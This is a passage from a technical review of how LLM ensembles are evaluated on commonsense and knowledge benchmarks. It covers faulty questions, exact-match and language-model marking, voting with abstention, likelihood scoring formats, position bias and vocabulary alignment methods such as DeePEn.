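| PIQA | 2 | 50% | 1,838 | 94.9% | 77.1% | 86.4% (Gemma 3 12B) |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 50% | 1,267 | 94.0% | 79.1% | 91.4% (Jev) |
| Social IQa | 3 | 33% | 1,954 | 84.4% | 64.5% | – |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 10,042 | 95.6% | 47.3% | 95.5% (Jev) |
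| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 20% | 1,221 | 88.9% | 55.9% | 88.2% (Jev) |

Recent scores come from the validation questions because the test answers for some of the benchmarks are not public, as *WinoWhat* (2025) explains for WinoGrande. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) compares model designs on the validation sets of PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

The human scores on PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA are themselves majority votes, with five voters for HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA and three for WinoGrande. One person alone would probably score lower. The samples were also small. The CommonsenseQA score comes from 100 questions, so it is uncertain by about plus or minus 6 points, and Jev's 88.2% could be above or below true human accuracy.

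An ensemble whose best member matches Jev could gain at most 4.5 points on HellaSwag, even if every answer key were correct. Ensembles of weaker models could gain more. *DeepSeek V4*, an online summary of that model's technical report, lists scores between 85.7% and 88.0% on HellaSwag and between 78.9% and 81.5% on WinoGrande for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Models of 1 to 2 billion parameters scored between 41% and 69% on HellaSwag in Chizhov and colleagues' tests.

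### Faulty and ambiguous questions

High scores on these tests don't necessarily come from common sense. Chizhov and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 HellaSwag validation questions for faults.

| Fault | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Grammar errors or typos in the scene | 30.9% |
| Grammar errors or typos in the correct ending | 24.1% |
| Grammar errors or typos in at least one wrong ending | 68.6% |
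| At least one wrong ending that is nonsense in itself | 85.1% |
| More than one acceptable ending | 8.0% |
| A wrong ending that fits better than the "correct" one | 1.1% |

One wrong ending is advice to improve a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". A model can reject it without reading the rest of the question.

Two people checked 100 of the questions. Gemini's grammar judgments matched each person's 69% to 82% of the time, but the two people agreed with each other only 40% of the time on whether a wrong ending was nonsense. They and Gemini almost never listed the same endings as acceptable alternatives. The 85.1% and 8.0% are therefore rough estimates, although HellaSwag clearly contains many badly written endings.

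Chizhov and colleagues also removed the scene and left only the endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. That figure includes wrong choices, so accuracy is easier to interpret. They ran the same check on other benchmarks with Gemma 3 12B:

| Test | Full question | Options only | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.2% | 64.6% | 25% |
| PIQA | 86.4% | 77.1% | 50% |
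| WinoGrande | 58.9% | 49.8% | 50% |

On PIQA, Gemma scored about as well without the goal as Yi-6B, a member of the DeePEn ensembles, did with it (76.15%). This is only partly a flaw in the test, because some physical common sense doesn't depend on the goal, such as knowing that nobody can inflate a tin can by blowing into it. But a score near 77% doesn't show that a model can match a method to a goal.

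WinoGrande passed this check because its options are single nouns, which give no clue to the answer without the sentence. Gemma's score on the full questions is oddly low compared with the 69.2% that *WinoWhat* lists for Llama 2 7B, an older and smaller model. The marking method may explain part of the difference. A high WinoGrande score is not conclusive evidence of commonsense reasoning. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* notes that UNICORN, a 2021 system, reached 91.2% "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". Jev's score is almost the same.

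Averaging probabilities may make an ensemble better at identifying which ending reads naturally, which would raise its HellaSwag score even if its reasoning had not improved. The length of the endings can also affect the score. Llama 3.2 1B chose correctly 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% of the time when it wasn't.

A different problem with Social IQa and CommonsenseQA is that several answers to a question may be reasonable. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) had five people rate every option for 125 questions from each test, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), without seeing the other options. In 22.4% of the questions, the answer key did not match the highest-rated option. In one question, Ash retook a failed test and did well, and the options for how Ash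 feels are relieved, accomplished and proud. "Proud" had the highest rating, 4.8, but the key gives another answer.

When people saw all the options together, their majority choice matched the key in over 87% of cases, so the disputed questions don't show that 22.4% of the keys are mistaken. They still affect scores, though. On CommonsenseQA, nine models averaged 63.4% on the disputed questions and 82.8% on the rest, while people scored 70.4% and 92.6%.

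Talmor and colleagues' own analysis points to the same problem. In 31 of 100 questions, a wrong option was a broader or narrower version of the right one. For instance, "child's room" is the right answer for where a well-used toy car is likely to be, and "own home" counts as wrong.

Social IQa's answer keys come from majority votes among crowd workers. If models have learned roughly what most people would say, a majority vote among the models may do well on such questions by predicting the crowd's preference more accurately, without any better understanding of the situation.

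### How the number of options affects a vote

On PIQA and WinoGrande there is only one wrong answer to each question, so two members that are both wrong always agree. On CommonsenseQA they can choose different wrong answers, and their votes then split. If a test has $K$ options and wrong answers spread evenly over them, the chance that two wrong members agree is

$$s = \frac{1}{K-1},$$

which is 1 with two options, 1/3 with four and 1/4 with five.

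Suppose the best member of an ensemble answers 85% of the questions correctly and two other members 75% each. Their errors are independent, and the best member decides when all three disagree. The vote rescues a question when the best member is wrong and both others are right, which happens in 0.15 × 0.75², or 8.4%, of cases. It damages a question when the best member is right and both others choose the same wrong answer:

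$$0.85 \times 0.25^2 \times s = 5.3\% \times s.$$

The gain is 8.4 − 5.3 = 3.1 points with two options and 8.4 − 1.3 = 7.1 points with five, although the members are no more accurate. A larger gain on CommonsenseQA than on PIQA therefore doesn't show that an ensemble is better suited to the kind of knowledge CommonsenseQA tests.

The difference is even larger with repeated sampling. If a model is right in 40% of its samples, a vote over five samples is right about 32% of the time on two-option questions but about 55% on five-option questions, assuming errors are spread evenly and ties are broken at random. With five options, each wrong answer gets only 15% of the samples on average, so the correct answer can win without a majority.

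Real errors are less evenly spread across the wrong options. Adversarial filtering and closely related options both produce wrong answers that models tend to choose. On one HellaSwag question about excuses for unfinished homework, BERT-Large gave 61.5% probability to a wrong, incoherent ending and 0.0% to another. If all members' errors fall on the same wrong option, a five-option question works like a two-option one and the advantage of having more options disappears.

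Error agreement is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a two-option test it is always 100%, because each question has only one wrong answer, so it can't show whether an ensemble's members make different mistakes. A tester has to check whether they fail on different questions instead.

Oracle accuracy is also easy to inflate on these tests. If a model has 80% accuracy, adding a member that guesses at random raises oracle accuracy to 90% on questions with two options, but only to 84% on questions with five. High oracle accuracy on PIQA or WinoGrande, which have two options per question, is therefore weak evidence that the members know different things.

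## Knowledge questions with written answers: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA

When questions need written answers, an ensemble's members are unlikely to guess correctly or agree by chance, but the answers are harder to mark than multiple-choice ones. People can word the same fact in many ways and the usual marking method accepts only a few, so an ensemble can gain points just by wording its answers differently.

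### Where the questions come from

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,956 questions and answers collected from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by an Allied campaign in the Aegean (*The Guns of Navarone*). In a sample of 200 questions, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. For these answers, the scorer also accepts other names that Wikipedia lists for the same thing.

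Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built *Natural Questions* from real Google searches. They took queries of at least eight words that several people had typed within a short time, such as what color John Wilkes Booth's hair was (jet-black). Annotators read a Wikipedia page from the top five search results and marked a short answer if they found one, which they did for about 36% of the queries. The team estimated that 84% of these short answers were right.

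Ensemble researchers usually work with an open version of Natural Questions, which comes from *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019). It keeps only questions with short answers, drops answers of more than five tokens and discards the Wikipedia page, which leaves 3,610 test questions. The open version of TriviaQA has 11,313. The paper also notes that quiz writers, unlike people searching Google, already know the answer and often put hints into the question.

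OpenAI built SimpleQA because TriviaQA and Natural Questions were becoming easy for strong models. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had trainers write questions with a single answer that would not change over time. One asks whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. The trainers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. A second trainer then answered it independently, and the question stayed only if the two answers matched. A third trainer answered 1,000 of the final 4,326 questions, and the team used the results to estimate that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

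SimpleQA is repetitive. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. To produce a revised test of 1,000 questions, they removed near-duplicates, questions with conflicting sources and questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages, and they balanced the topics. When choosing between questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. This puts an ensemble of these three models at a disadvantage, just as MMLU-Pro disadvantages the models used to filter its questions.

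FACTS Parametric, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), is a newer test of the same kind. Its questions reflect what many users ask about, and Wikipedia must support every answer, so a model likely saw each fact in training.

### Answering from memory or from documents

A system can answer these questions from memory or look the answers up, and scores from the two methods are not comparable. Joshi and colleagues designed TriviaQA as a reading test with about six documents per question. A person who had the Wikipedia documents answered 79.7% correctly. Later systems searched Wikipedia themselves, and the hints in quiz questions affected which kind of search worked best. In a 2019 paper, keyword search scored higher than learned search on TriviaQA (47.1% to 45.0%) but lower on Natural Questions (26.5% to 33.3%).

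Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified for models with search tools, while the best model without search tools scored 55.6%. If one member of an ensemble could search the web, that member would probably account for most of the ensemble's gain.

Ensemble papers normally use these benchmarks to test what models remember. Huang et al. and Zeng et al. both scored answers by exact match, and neither paper describes retrieving documents.

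| Test | Test questions | High score from memory | Marker | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (open) | 11,313 | 86.8% (GPT-4) | People | 2023 |
| Natural Questions (open) | 3,610 | 80.3% (GPT-4) | People | 2023 |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Language model | 2025 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | 55.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Language model | 2025 |

The GPT-4 scores come from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) and the Gemini scores from Haas and colleagues. The Gemini scores are F-scores, which are almost the same as accuracy for a model that answers nearly every question. The best models of late 2026 are much newer and probably score higher. TriviaQA and Natural Questions can still distinguish between small open-weight models. In the DeePEn experiments, for example, LLaMA2-13B scored 74.32% on TriviaQA and 28.67% on Natural Questions, although the Natural Questions score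 is low partly because of how the answers were marked.

### Exact match and the correct answers it rejects

Exact match marks an answer in four steps:

1. Convert it to lower case.
2. Delete the punctuation.
3. Delete the articles "a", "an" and "the".
4. Clean up every accepted answer in the same way, and mark the model's answer correct if it is identical to one of them.

"The Guns of Navarone." becomes "guns of navarone" and passes. "It was The Guns of Navarone" becomes "it was guns of navarone" and fails.

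Some papers also report a word-overlap score, F1, which gives partial credit:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the answer} + \text{words in the accepted answer}}.$$

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, collected 493 answers that exact match had rejected and people had accepted. These are some of the reasons they found:

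| Reason | Question | Answers that do not match |
|---|---|---|
| Another name | Earlier name of Beijing | "Peking" and "Jicheng" |
| Extra words | When Michael Jordan returned to the NBA | "1995" and a full sentence containing "1995" |
| Different precision | When the US flag gained its 50th star | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" |
| Answer changed over time | When the next episode of *iZombie* airs | "February 26, 2018" and "May 07, 2018" |
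| Wrong answer key | Largest ethnic group in Mexico | "K'iche" (accepted) and "Mestizos" (correct) |

Punctuation causes failures too. If the script deletes the hyphen in "s-block", the result is "sblock", which doesn't match "s block". About half of the 493 answers expressed an accepted answer in different words. Another 21% answered questions that have many possible answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly. A further 15% were more or less precise than the answer key, and 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys.

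Exact match also marks garbled answers wrong. A token-level ensemble that outputs "assachusetts", as one did in Huang and colleagues' tests, gets no credit for identifying the state.

### How far exact match is from human judgement

Kamalloo and colleagues ran 12 systems on 301 questions from Natural Questions. Two people judged all 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system had written them, and a third person settled their 202 disagreements. The table shows three of the systems. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, answered from memory, and EMDR² searched Wikipedia.

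| System | Exact match | People | InstructGPT as marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no solved examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | 77.1% |
| InstructGPT, 64 solved examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 67.8% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 68.4% |

EMDR² had the highest exact-match score of all 12 systems, but the human judges put InstructGPT with examples first. InstructGPT led by only about eight questions, so the order of these two is uncertain, but its exact-match score was certainly far too low.

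Solved examples raised InstructGPT's exact-match score by 21.3 points but its score from human graders by only 4.4, so most of the exact-match improvement came from writing answers in the expected short form. An ensemble's exact-match score can rise for the same reason if one member answers briefly and the combining method favors its style, even if the ensemble answers no more questions correctly than its best member.

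*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* compared string matching with human marking for five systems on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, ChatGPT scored 7.2 points above an earlier GPT-3.5 model by string matching but 7.3 points below it by human marking. On TriviaQA, the two methods ranked the five systems identically, and their scores differed by at most 4.7 points. TriviaQA's longer lists of accepted names probably explain much of this closer agreement, so a small gain measured by string matching is more believable on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions.

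### Marking by a language model

Many researchers now have a language model mark answers by giving it the question, the accepted answer and the answer to be marked. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, InstructGPT accepted about 70% of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected, but it also accepted wrong answers. When InstructGPT answered questions without being given examples, it wrote long answers. Among those that human judges marked wrong, 47 contained claims that the judges could not trace to any source. InstructGPT accepted 30 of these 47 as correct, and GPT-4 accepted 9. These mistakes help explain why InstructGPT ranked its own two versions in the opposite order from the human judges.

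Markers have improved since then. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 models with human annotators, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.801, and 27 of the models agreed with them about as well, including gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open-weight model, at 0.765. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), word overlap correlated with human judgements at only 0.451, even at the most lenient cut-off, while the weakest of three language-model markers reached 0.653.

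String comparison can still be good enough to rank whole systems. *CUS-QA* (2025) found that it ranked them well on text questions, with correlations above 0.85, because many of the answers were names. But counting rescued and damaged questions depends on marking each answer correctly, and *CUS-QA* found language models more reliable for that.

The instructions to the marker also affect the score. SimpleQA's original instructions required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure. Haas and colleagues instead gave an acceptable range for each number, so 8,333 counts as correct where the source says 8,282. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5% to 58.4%. Many published ensemble gains are no larger than this 1.9-point increase, so the ensemble and its best member need the same marker with the same instructions.

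### Voting when the answers are free text

An ensemble that votes on written answers needs a rule for when two answers are the same. Suppose four members answer the question of who chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution. The correct answer is B. R. Ambedkar, and the answer key lists the name only in that form. The right-hand column shows the sum of each answer's F1 word overlap with the other three.

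| Member's answer | Exact match | Total similarity to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Ambedkar | Wrong | 0.50 + 0.40 + 0 = 0.90 |
| B. R. Ambedkar | Correct | 0.50 + 0.86 + 0 = 1.36 |
| Dr. B. R. Ambedkar | Wrong | 0.40 + 0.86 + 0 = 1.26 |
| Rajendra Prasad | Wrong | 0 |

Every answer gets one vote if the system counts identical strings, but Ambedkar wins by three votes to one if it groups answers by meaning. A language model can group the answers by judging which are equivalent. Differences in precision complicate this, because "1960" is compatible with both "July 4, 1960" and "May 2, 1960", which contradict each other. The system must also choose which wording to output for the winning group.

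The grouping of answers should not use the benchmark's own list of accepted answers. That list would merge different wordings of the right answer but not different wordings of the same wrong answer, which would give the ensemble an advantage it would not have in real use.

Minimum Bayes risk avoids grouping by choosing the answer that is most similar to all the others:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a_i} \sum_{j \neq i} \text{similarity}(a_i, a_j).$$

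The name comes from statistics, where "risk" means expected loss. The loss here is how much an answer differs from the others. In the example, the method chooses "B. R. Ambedkar".

Exact match would count this as a rescued question if the best member had written "Ambedkar" or "Dr. B. R. Ambedkar", even though that member knew the fact. The answer most similar to the rest tends to have the most conventional wording, which is also the wording an answer key is most likely to contain. The method can therefore raise an exact-match score without adding any knowledge.

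Huang and colleagues used minimum Bayes risk as a comparison method with four members. They measured similarity with chrF, which compares short sequences of characters, after finding that it worked better than counting the edits that turn one answer into another. The gain over the best member was 1.61 points on Natural Questions and exactly zero on TriviaQA. The method may gain by favouring conventional wording, which would help less on TriviaQA because it accepts more names for the same thing. The difference could also arise because the four members' scores were closer together on Natural Questions. Marking both sets of answers with a language model would help to decide between these explanations. If the gain disappeared, it came from the wording.

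Similar wording is also a poor guide to whether two dates or numbers match. "October 23, 2018" and "October 28, 2018" differ by one digit, but only one can be correct. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, so grouping answers by meaning is safer there.

### When the ensemble gives no answer

A vote can also return no answer if too few members agree. SimpleQA's marking suits such a vote because it counts an answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues summarize the result in an F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. If $c$ is the share of all questions the system answers correctly and $a$ is the share it attempts, this simplifies to

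$$F = \frac{2c}{1 + a}.$$

They also describe a penalty score, in which a correct answer earns one point, a missing answer zero, and a wrong answer costs $p$ points. The following invented example shows how four systems could do on 100 questions, with a penalty of $p = 3$:

| System | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Correct when answering | F-score | Penalty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best member | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% | −100 |
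| Most common answer of five | 53 | 47 | 0 | 53% | 53% | −88 |
| At least three of five agree | 46 | 24 | 30 | 66% | 54% | −26 |
| All five agree | 28 | 6 | 66 | 82% | 42% | +10 |

Taking the most common answer gives the highest accuracy, the three-of-five rule gives the highest F-score, and the unanimous rule gives the highest penalty score. A paper that reports only one of these scores therefore in effect decides which rule ranks first. If it reports how many questions were answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered, readers can apply the penalty that fits their own use.

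The F-score can reward guessing, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. By the formula above, attempting one more question raises the expected F-score whenever the answer's chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A system with an F-score of 50% therefore benefits from any guess that is more than 25% likely to be right. Under scoring with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

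Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 19.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% and got 55.9% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 55.3%. A paper on ensembles has to state how it handles "I don't know" replies, because if four of an ensemble's five members decline and the fifth guesses, the ensemble declines when those replies count as votes but outputs the guess when they are ignored.

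Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a reasonable basis for deciding when to answer. Wei and colleagues asked several models each question 100 times and grouped identical answer strings. For every model, accuracy rose with the frequency of the most common answer, and for o1-preview accuracy roughly equaled that frequency. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, it was consistently higher than their accuracy.

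Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, counted correct, wrong and unanswered questions for votes of five models on ten benchmarks, though not on free-text knowledge questions. They compared ensembles whose members produced differently structured text with other ensembles of similar ability. When at least three members had to agree, the more varied ensembles gave 72.4 correct and 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, and the others gave 71.6 and 12.7. The varied ensembles therefore gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers, which can't be seen from the 0.8-point gain in accuracy alone. When four members had to agree, the varied ensembles answered fewer questions than the others but were no more accurate on those they answered.

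A single model can also abstain, for instance by declining to answer when its repeated samples disagree. A fair comparison therefore lets the ensemble's best member leave as many questions unanswered as the full ensemble does, then counts the wrong answers of each.

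## Checking how the answers were produced and marked

Two papers can report scores 20 points apart for the same model on the same multiple-choice test, depending on how the researchers present the options and determine the model's choice. The gains in the DeePEn experiments were much smaller, mostly between 1 and 3 points.

### From a model's output to a choice

In likelihood scoring, a script picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability, so the model doesn't write an answer. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, describes two ways of doing this. In letter scoring, the prompt lists the options under the letters A, B, C and so on, and the script compares the probabilities of the letters as the next token. In full-text scoring, often called the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the script adds each option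 in turn and computes the probability of its text. Because the options never appear together, this method can't handle an option such as "none of the above".

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long option tends to get a low value even when it is right. The usual correction is to divide the logarithm of the probability by the length of the option:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\ln P(\text{option} \mid \text{question})}{\text{length of the option}}$$

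There is no agreed unit of length. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, count tokens. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, in *LLaMA*, count characters on most tests, and *Global PIQA* (2025), a multilingual relative of PIQA, counts bytes. Another correction compares the option's probability after the question with its probability after the bare word "Answer:", which removes the advantage of common phrases:

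$$\text{score} = \ln \frac{P(\text{option} \mid \text{question})}{P(\text{option} \mid \text{"Answer:"})}$$

Alternatively, the model writes out its reasoning and ends with a letter, and a program searches the text for that letter.

These methods can give different results for the same question. Suppose the question is how to keep a cut apple from turning brown, and the options are A, "warm it", and B, "brush it with lemon juice". The numbers below are invented.

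| Method | A: "warm it" | B: "brush it with lemon juice" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probability | 0.55 | 0.40 | A |
| Full text, no correction | −7.0 | −12.5 | A |
| Full text, per token (2 and 5 tokens) | −3.5 | −2.5 | B |
| Full text, per character (7 and 25 characters) | −1.0 | −0.5 | B |
| Full text, compared with "Answer:" | 3.0 | 8.0 | B |
| Letter at the end of written reasoning | – | "B" | B |

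The model is the same in every row. If a paper marked the best member by letter and the ensemble by full text per character, it would count this question as rescued, even though combining the models had contributed nothing.

Gu and colleagues point out that most models have one token for a letter at the start of a line and another for the same letter after a space. A script that looks up the wrong token compares probabilities that have little to do with the model's answer.

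### Which tests suit which method

Lee and colleagues scored 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families both ways, without solved examples. The table gives average accuracy.

| Test | Letter scoring | Full-text scoring | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% | +36.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% | +29.7 |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% | +23.5 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% | −7.5 |
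| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% | −36.4 |

Exam questions often ask "which of the following", and a model can hardly answer them without seeing the options. Scoring each option as a continuation of the text suits HellaSwag and PIQA, because the right option continues the text naturally, as language models learn to do in training. Solved examples in the prompt narrow the gaps between the two methods, but even with ten examples the less suitable method often scores lower.

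The appropriate scoring format also depends on the strength of the model. Gu and colleagues recommend full-text scoring for small base models, many of which can't connect an option with its letter, and allow letter scoring for stronger ones. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows their standard by scoring each model both ways and reporting the better result. That is reasonable for single models, but researchers testing an ensemble would have to give its best member the same choice of two formats, preferably using validation questions to choose.

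### The same model in two papers

Huang and colleagues report a PIQA score of 59.68% for LLaMA-2-13B, one of their six models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's paper on the model, reports 80.5%.

| Test | DeePEn paper | Llama 2 paper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 59.68% | 80.5% | −20.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 59.32% | 49.4% | +9.9 |
| MMLU | 55.07% | 54.8% | +0.3 |
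| GSM8K | 29.80% | 28.7% | +1.1 |

The close match on MMLU and GSM8K makes it unlikely that Huang and colleagues ran a damaged copy of the model. Neither paper used solved examples on PIQA or ARC-Challenge, so the number of examples can't explain the differences there either.

The marking method probably explains why Huang and colleagues' Llama 2 scores differ from Meta's. Meta ran its tests with an internal library. The earlier LLaMA paper describes Meta's rule as scoring the full text of each option, mostly with a correction for its length in characters, and Gu and colleagues list the Llama 2 result on ARC-Challenge under the same method. Huang and colleagues say only that they used OpenCompass scripts and chose the option with the highest likelihood, which could mean the likelihood of its letter or of its text. They almost certainly scored letters, because their score is much lower than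 Meta's on PIQA and higher on ARC-Challenge, the pattern Lee and colleagues found for letter scoring.

Other models' scores also vary with the scoring method, and differences in the number of solved examples make scores even harder to compare. Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores for LLaMA-2-13B that range from 48.8% to 67.6%. With 25 examples and full-text scoring, one leaderboard put it at 59.4% and the newer Llama-3-8B at 60.2%. With the same number of examples but letter scoring, the two models scored 67.6% and 78.6%.

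In Huang and colleagues' main comparison, DeePEn itself gained at most 2.72 points on PIQA, or 50 of the 1,838 questions. Meta's score for LLaMA-2-13B is higher than theirs by about 383 questions. By Meta's method, this single model scores higher than every ensemble in the comparison, the best of which reached 78.98%. LLaMA-2-70B also scored lower in Huang and colleagues' tests, with 71.27% compared with 82.8% in Meta's. That put it below Yi-6B, a model less than a tenth of its size.

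Huang and colleagues marked the members and the DeePEn ensembles by the same rule, so the ensembles did answer more questions correctly in that format. The gains may reflect more knowledge or better handling of the format. A model may give a high probability to the text about lemon juice but fail to connect it with the letter B. Averaging its letter probabilities with those of a model that makes the connection would raise the score, even if both models already encoded the fact.

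Scoring the members and the ensemble by full text as well would help to separate the two explanations. This doesn't require a common vocabulary, because each member can compute the probability of every option with its own tokens, and the system can then average the members' scores for each option. Length is better measured in characters or bytes than in tokens, since models with different vocabularies divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. If the PIQA gain disappears under full-text scoring, it came largely from the format. A gain of similar size in both formats would be better evidence that the members had complementary knowledge.

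### Preferences for certain positions

Position bias is a model's tendency to favour an option because of its position or letter, regardless of its content. It affects letter scoring most. Lee and colleagues cite several studies in which changing only the order of the options changed the results. Their own HellaSwag results suggest that such effects can be strong. With letter scoring, the models scored only 9 points above chance on questions that they mostly answered correctly with full-text scoring, so something other than the content of the endings must have decided many of their letter choices.

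Another of their experiments gives indirect evidence that this was often the position. Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier to choose between letter and full-text scoring for each question. With its help, Llama 3.1 8B scored 91.0% on PIQA, 9.7 points more than with the better of the two methods. They attribute the gain to models' hidden preferences for one format or the other, which vary from question to question. But the classifier's input included "the index of the answer", which presumably means the position of the correct option.

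If so, there is a simpler explanation. Suppose that letter scoring nearly always picks the same position. The classifier can then choose letter scoring when the correct option is in that position and full-text scoring when it isn't. With $K$ options, correct answers spread evenly over the positions, and a full-text accuracy of $c$, this gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{K} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) c.$$

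The formula comes close to the reported scores:

| Model and test | Better single method | Formula | Reported with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, PIQA | 76.7% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIQA | 81.3% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, HellaSwag | 62.8% | 72.1% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HellaSwag | 78.5% | 83.9% | 83.6% |

Position bias probably accounts for most of the gain on PIQA and HellaSwag, but the fit is worse on WinoGrande, so it may not be the full explanation. The classifier works like a router that chooses between two answers from one model, and a router with access to the position of the correct option can gain 10 points without any new knowledge.

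Position bias can also produce a gain in an ordinary vote. For example, members X, Y and Z might all give nearly equal probability to the right answer and one tempting wrong answer on a set of four-option questions. X is slightly biased towards A, Y towards B and Z towards C, and each picks the wrong answer only when that answer is in the position the member favours. At most one member is therefore wrong on any question, and the other two outvote it.

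| Position of the tempting answer | X | Y | Z | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | right | right |
| B | right | wrong | right | right |
| C | right | right | wrong | right |
| D | right | right | right | right |

Each member gets 75% of these questions right and the vote gets all of them. If these questions make up a fifth of the test, the vote gains 5 points over the best member. If all three members favoured A, they would fail on the same questions and the vote would gain nothing.

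X could have achieved the same result alone. If the script gives X each question four times, shifting every option by one position each time, the tempting answer is option A only once, and X votes three to one for the right answer. Cancelling biases therefore does raise the test score, but it doesn't require an ensemble.

Solved examples can also introduce bias. Gu and colleagues chose theirs by hand, partly to avoid sets in which, say, four of the five correct answers are A.

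### Unreadable and refused answers

Likelihood scoring always yields a choice, even if the model gives most of its probability to something that isn't an option. A model that writes out its answer may refuse, name two options, or never state a letter, and most scripts count such cases as wrong. *Global PIQA* lets instruction-trained models write up to 2,048 tokens and then searches the text for the answer, so a model that is still reasoning at the limit gets no credit.

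An ensemble can outscore its best member simply because the marking script can't read some of that member's answers. Suppose the best member answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and 250 wrongly, and the script can't read its other 50 answers. A vote that ignores unreadable answers uses the other members' choice on those 50 questions and gets 35 of them right. If nothing else changes, the ensemble gains 3.5 percentage points. Asking the best member again for just the letter of its answer might have recovered as many correct answers.

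Format failures can also remove a rival method from the comparison. GenFuser, part of a system called LLM-Blender, merges the members' answers into a new text. Huang and colleagues left it out because it didn't keep to the expected answer format, and Yu and colleagues because it refused to answer a significant share of the questions. Xu, Lu and Zhang (2024) kept it in *Bridging the Gap between Different Vocabularies for LLM Ensemble*, where LLM-Blender scored 32.19% on Natural Questions, 3.60 points above the best member and 1.55 above their own method. A method that fails in one set-up may therefore do well in another, possibly because the members and prompts differ.

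### Averaging models with different vocabularies

Token-level ensembling can also create unreadable text, because models with different vocabularies don't have a single list of tokens to average over. Among Huang and colleagues' six models, LLaMA-2-13B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and InternLM-20B has one of 103,168, and all six share only about 18,000 tokens.

In GaC, the merged-vocabulary method of Yu and colleagues, each member model gives probability zero to any token missing from its own vocabulary. After averaging, the system turns the chosen token back into text, and each member splits that text into its own tokens before the next step. If two members split the same word differently, they assign their probabilities for it to different tokens. Yu and colleagues consider this rare, because any two of the models they compared split more than 90% of 5,000 common English words identically.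 But even if only 5% of words were split differently, a 200-word solution would contain about ten of them, and the rate is probably higher for names and technical terms.

UniTE aligns only the most probable tokens from each model in the ensemble, which saves computation and avoids matching tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens. *Dynamic Collaboration of Multi-Language Models based on Minimal Complete Semantic Units* (2025) argues that aligning vocabularies still inevitably introduces noise.

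DeePEn avoids matching tokens one by one. It works as follows:

1. For every token, compute how similar its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) is to the embedding of each shared token.
2. At each step of writing, average these similarities for each member, weighted by the member's probabilities for the next token. The result has the same length for all members.
3. Average the results across members.
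4. Adjust the probabilities of one main model in a few small steps, usually five, until they produce nearly the same similarities as that average.
5. Write the token that now has the highest probability in the main model.

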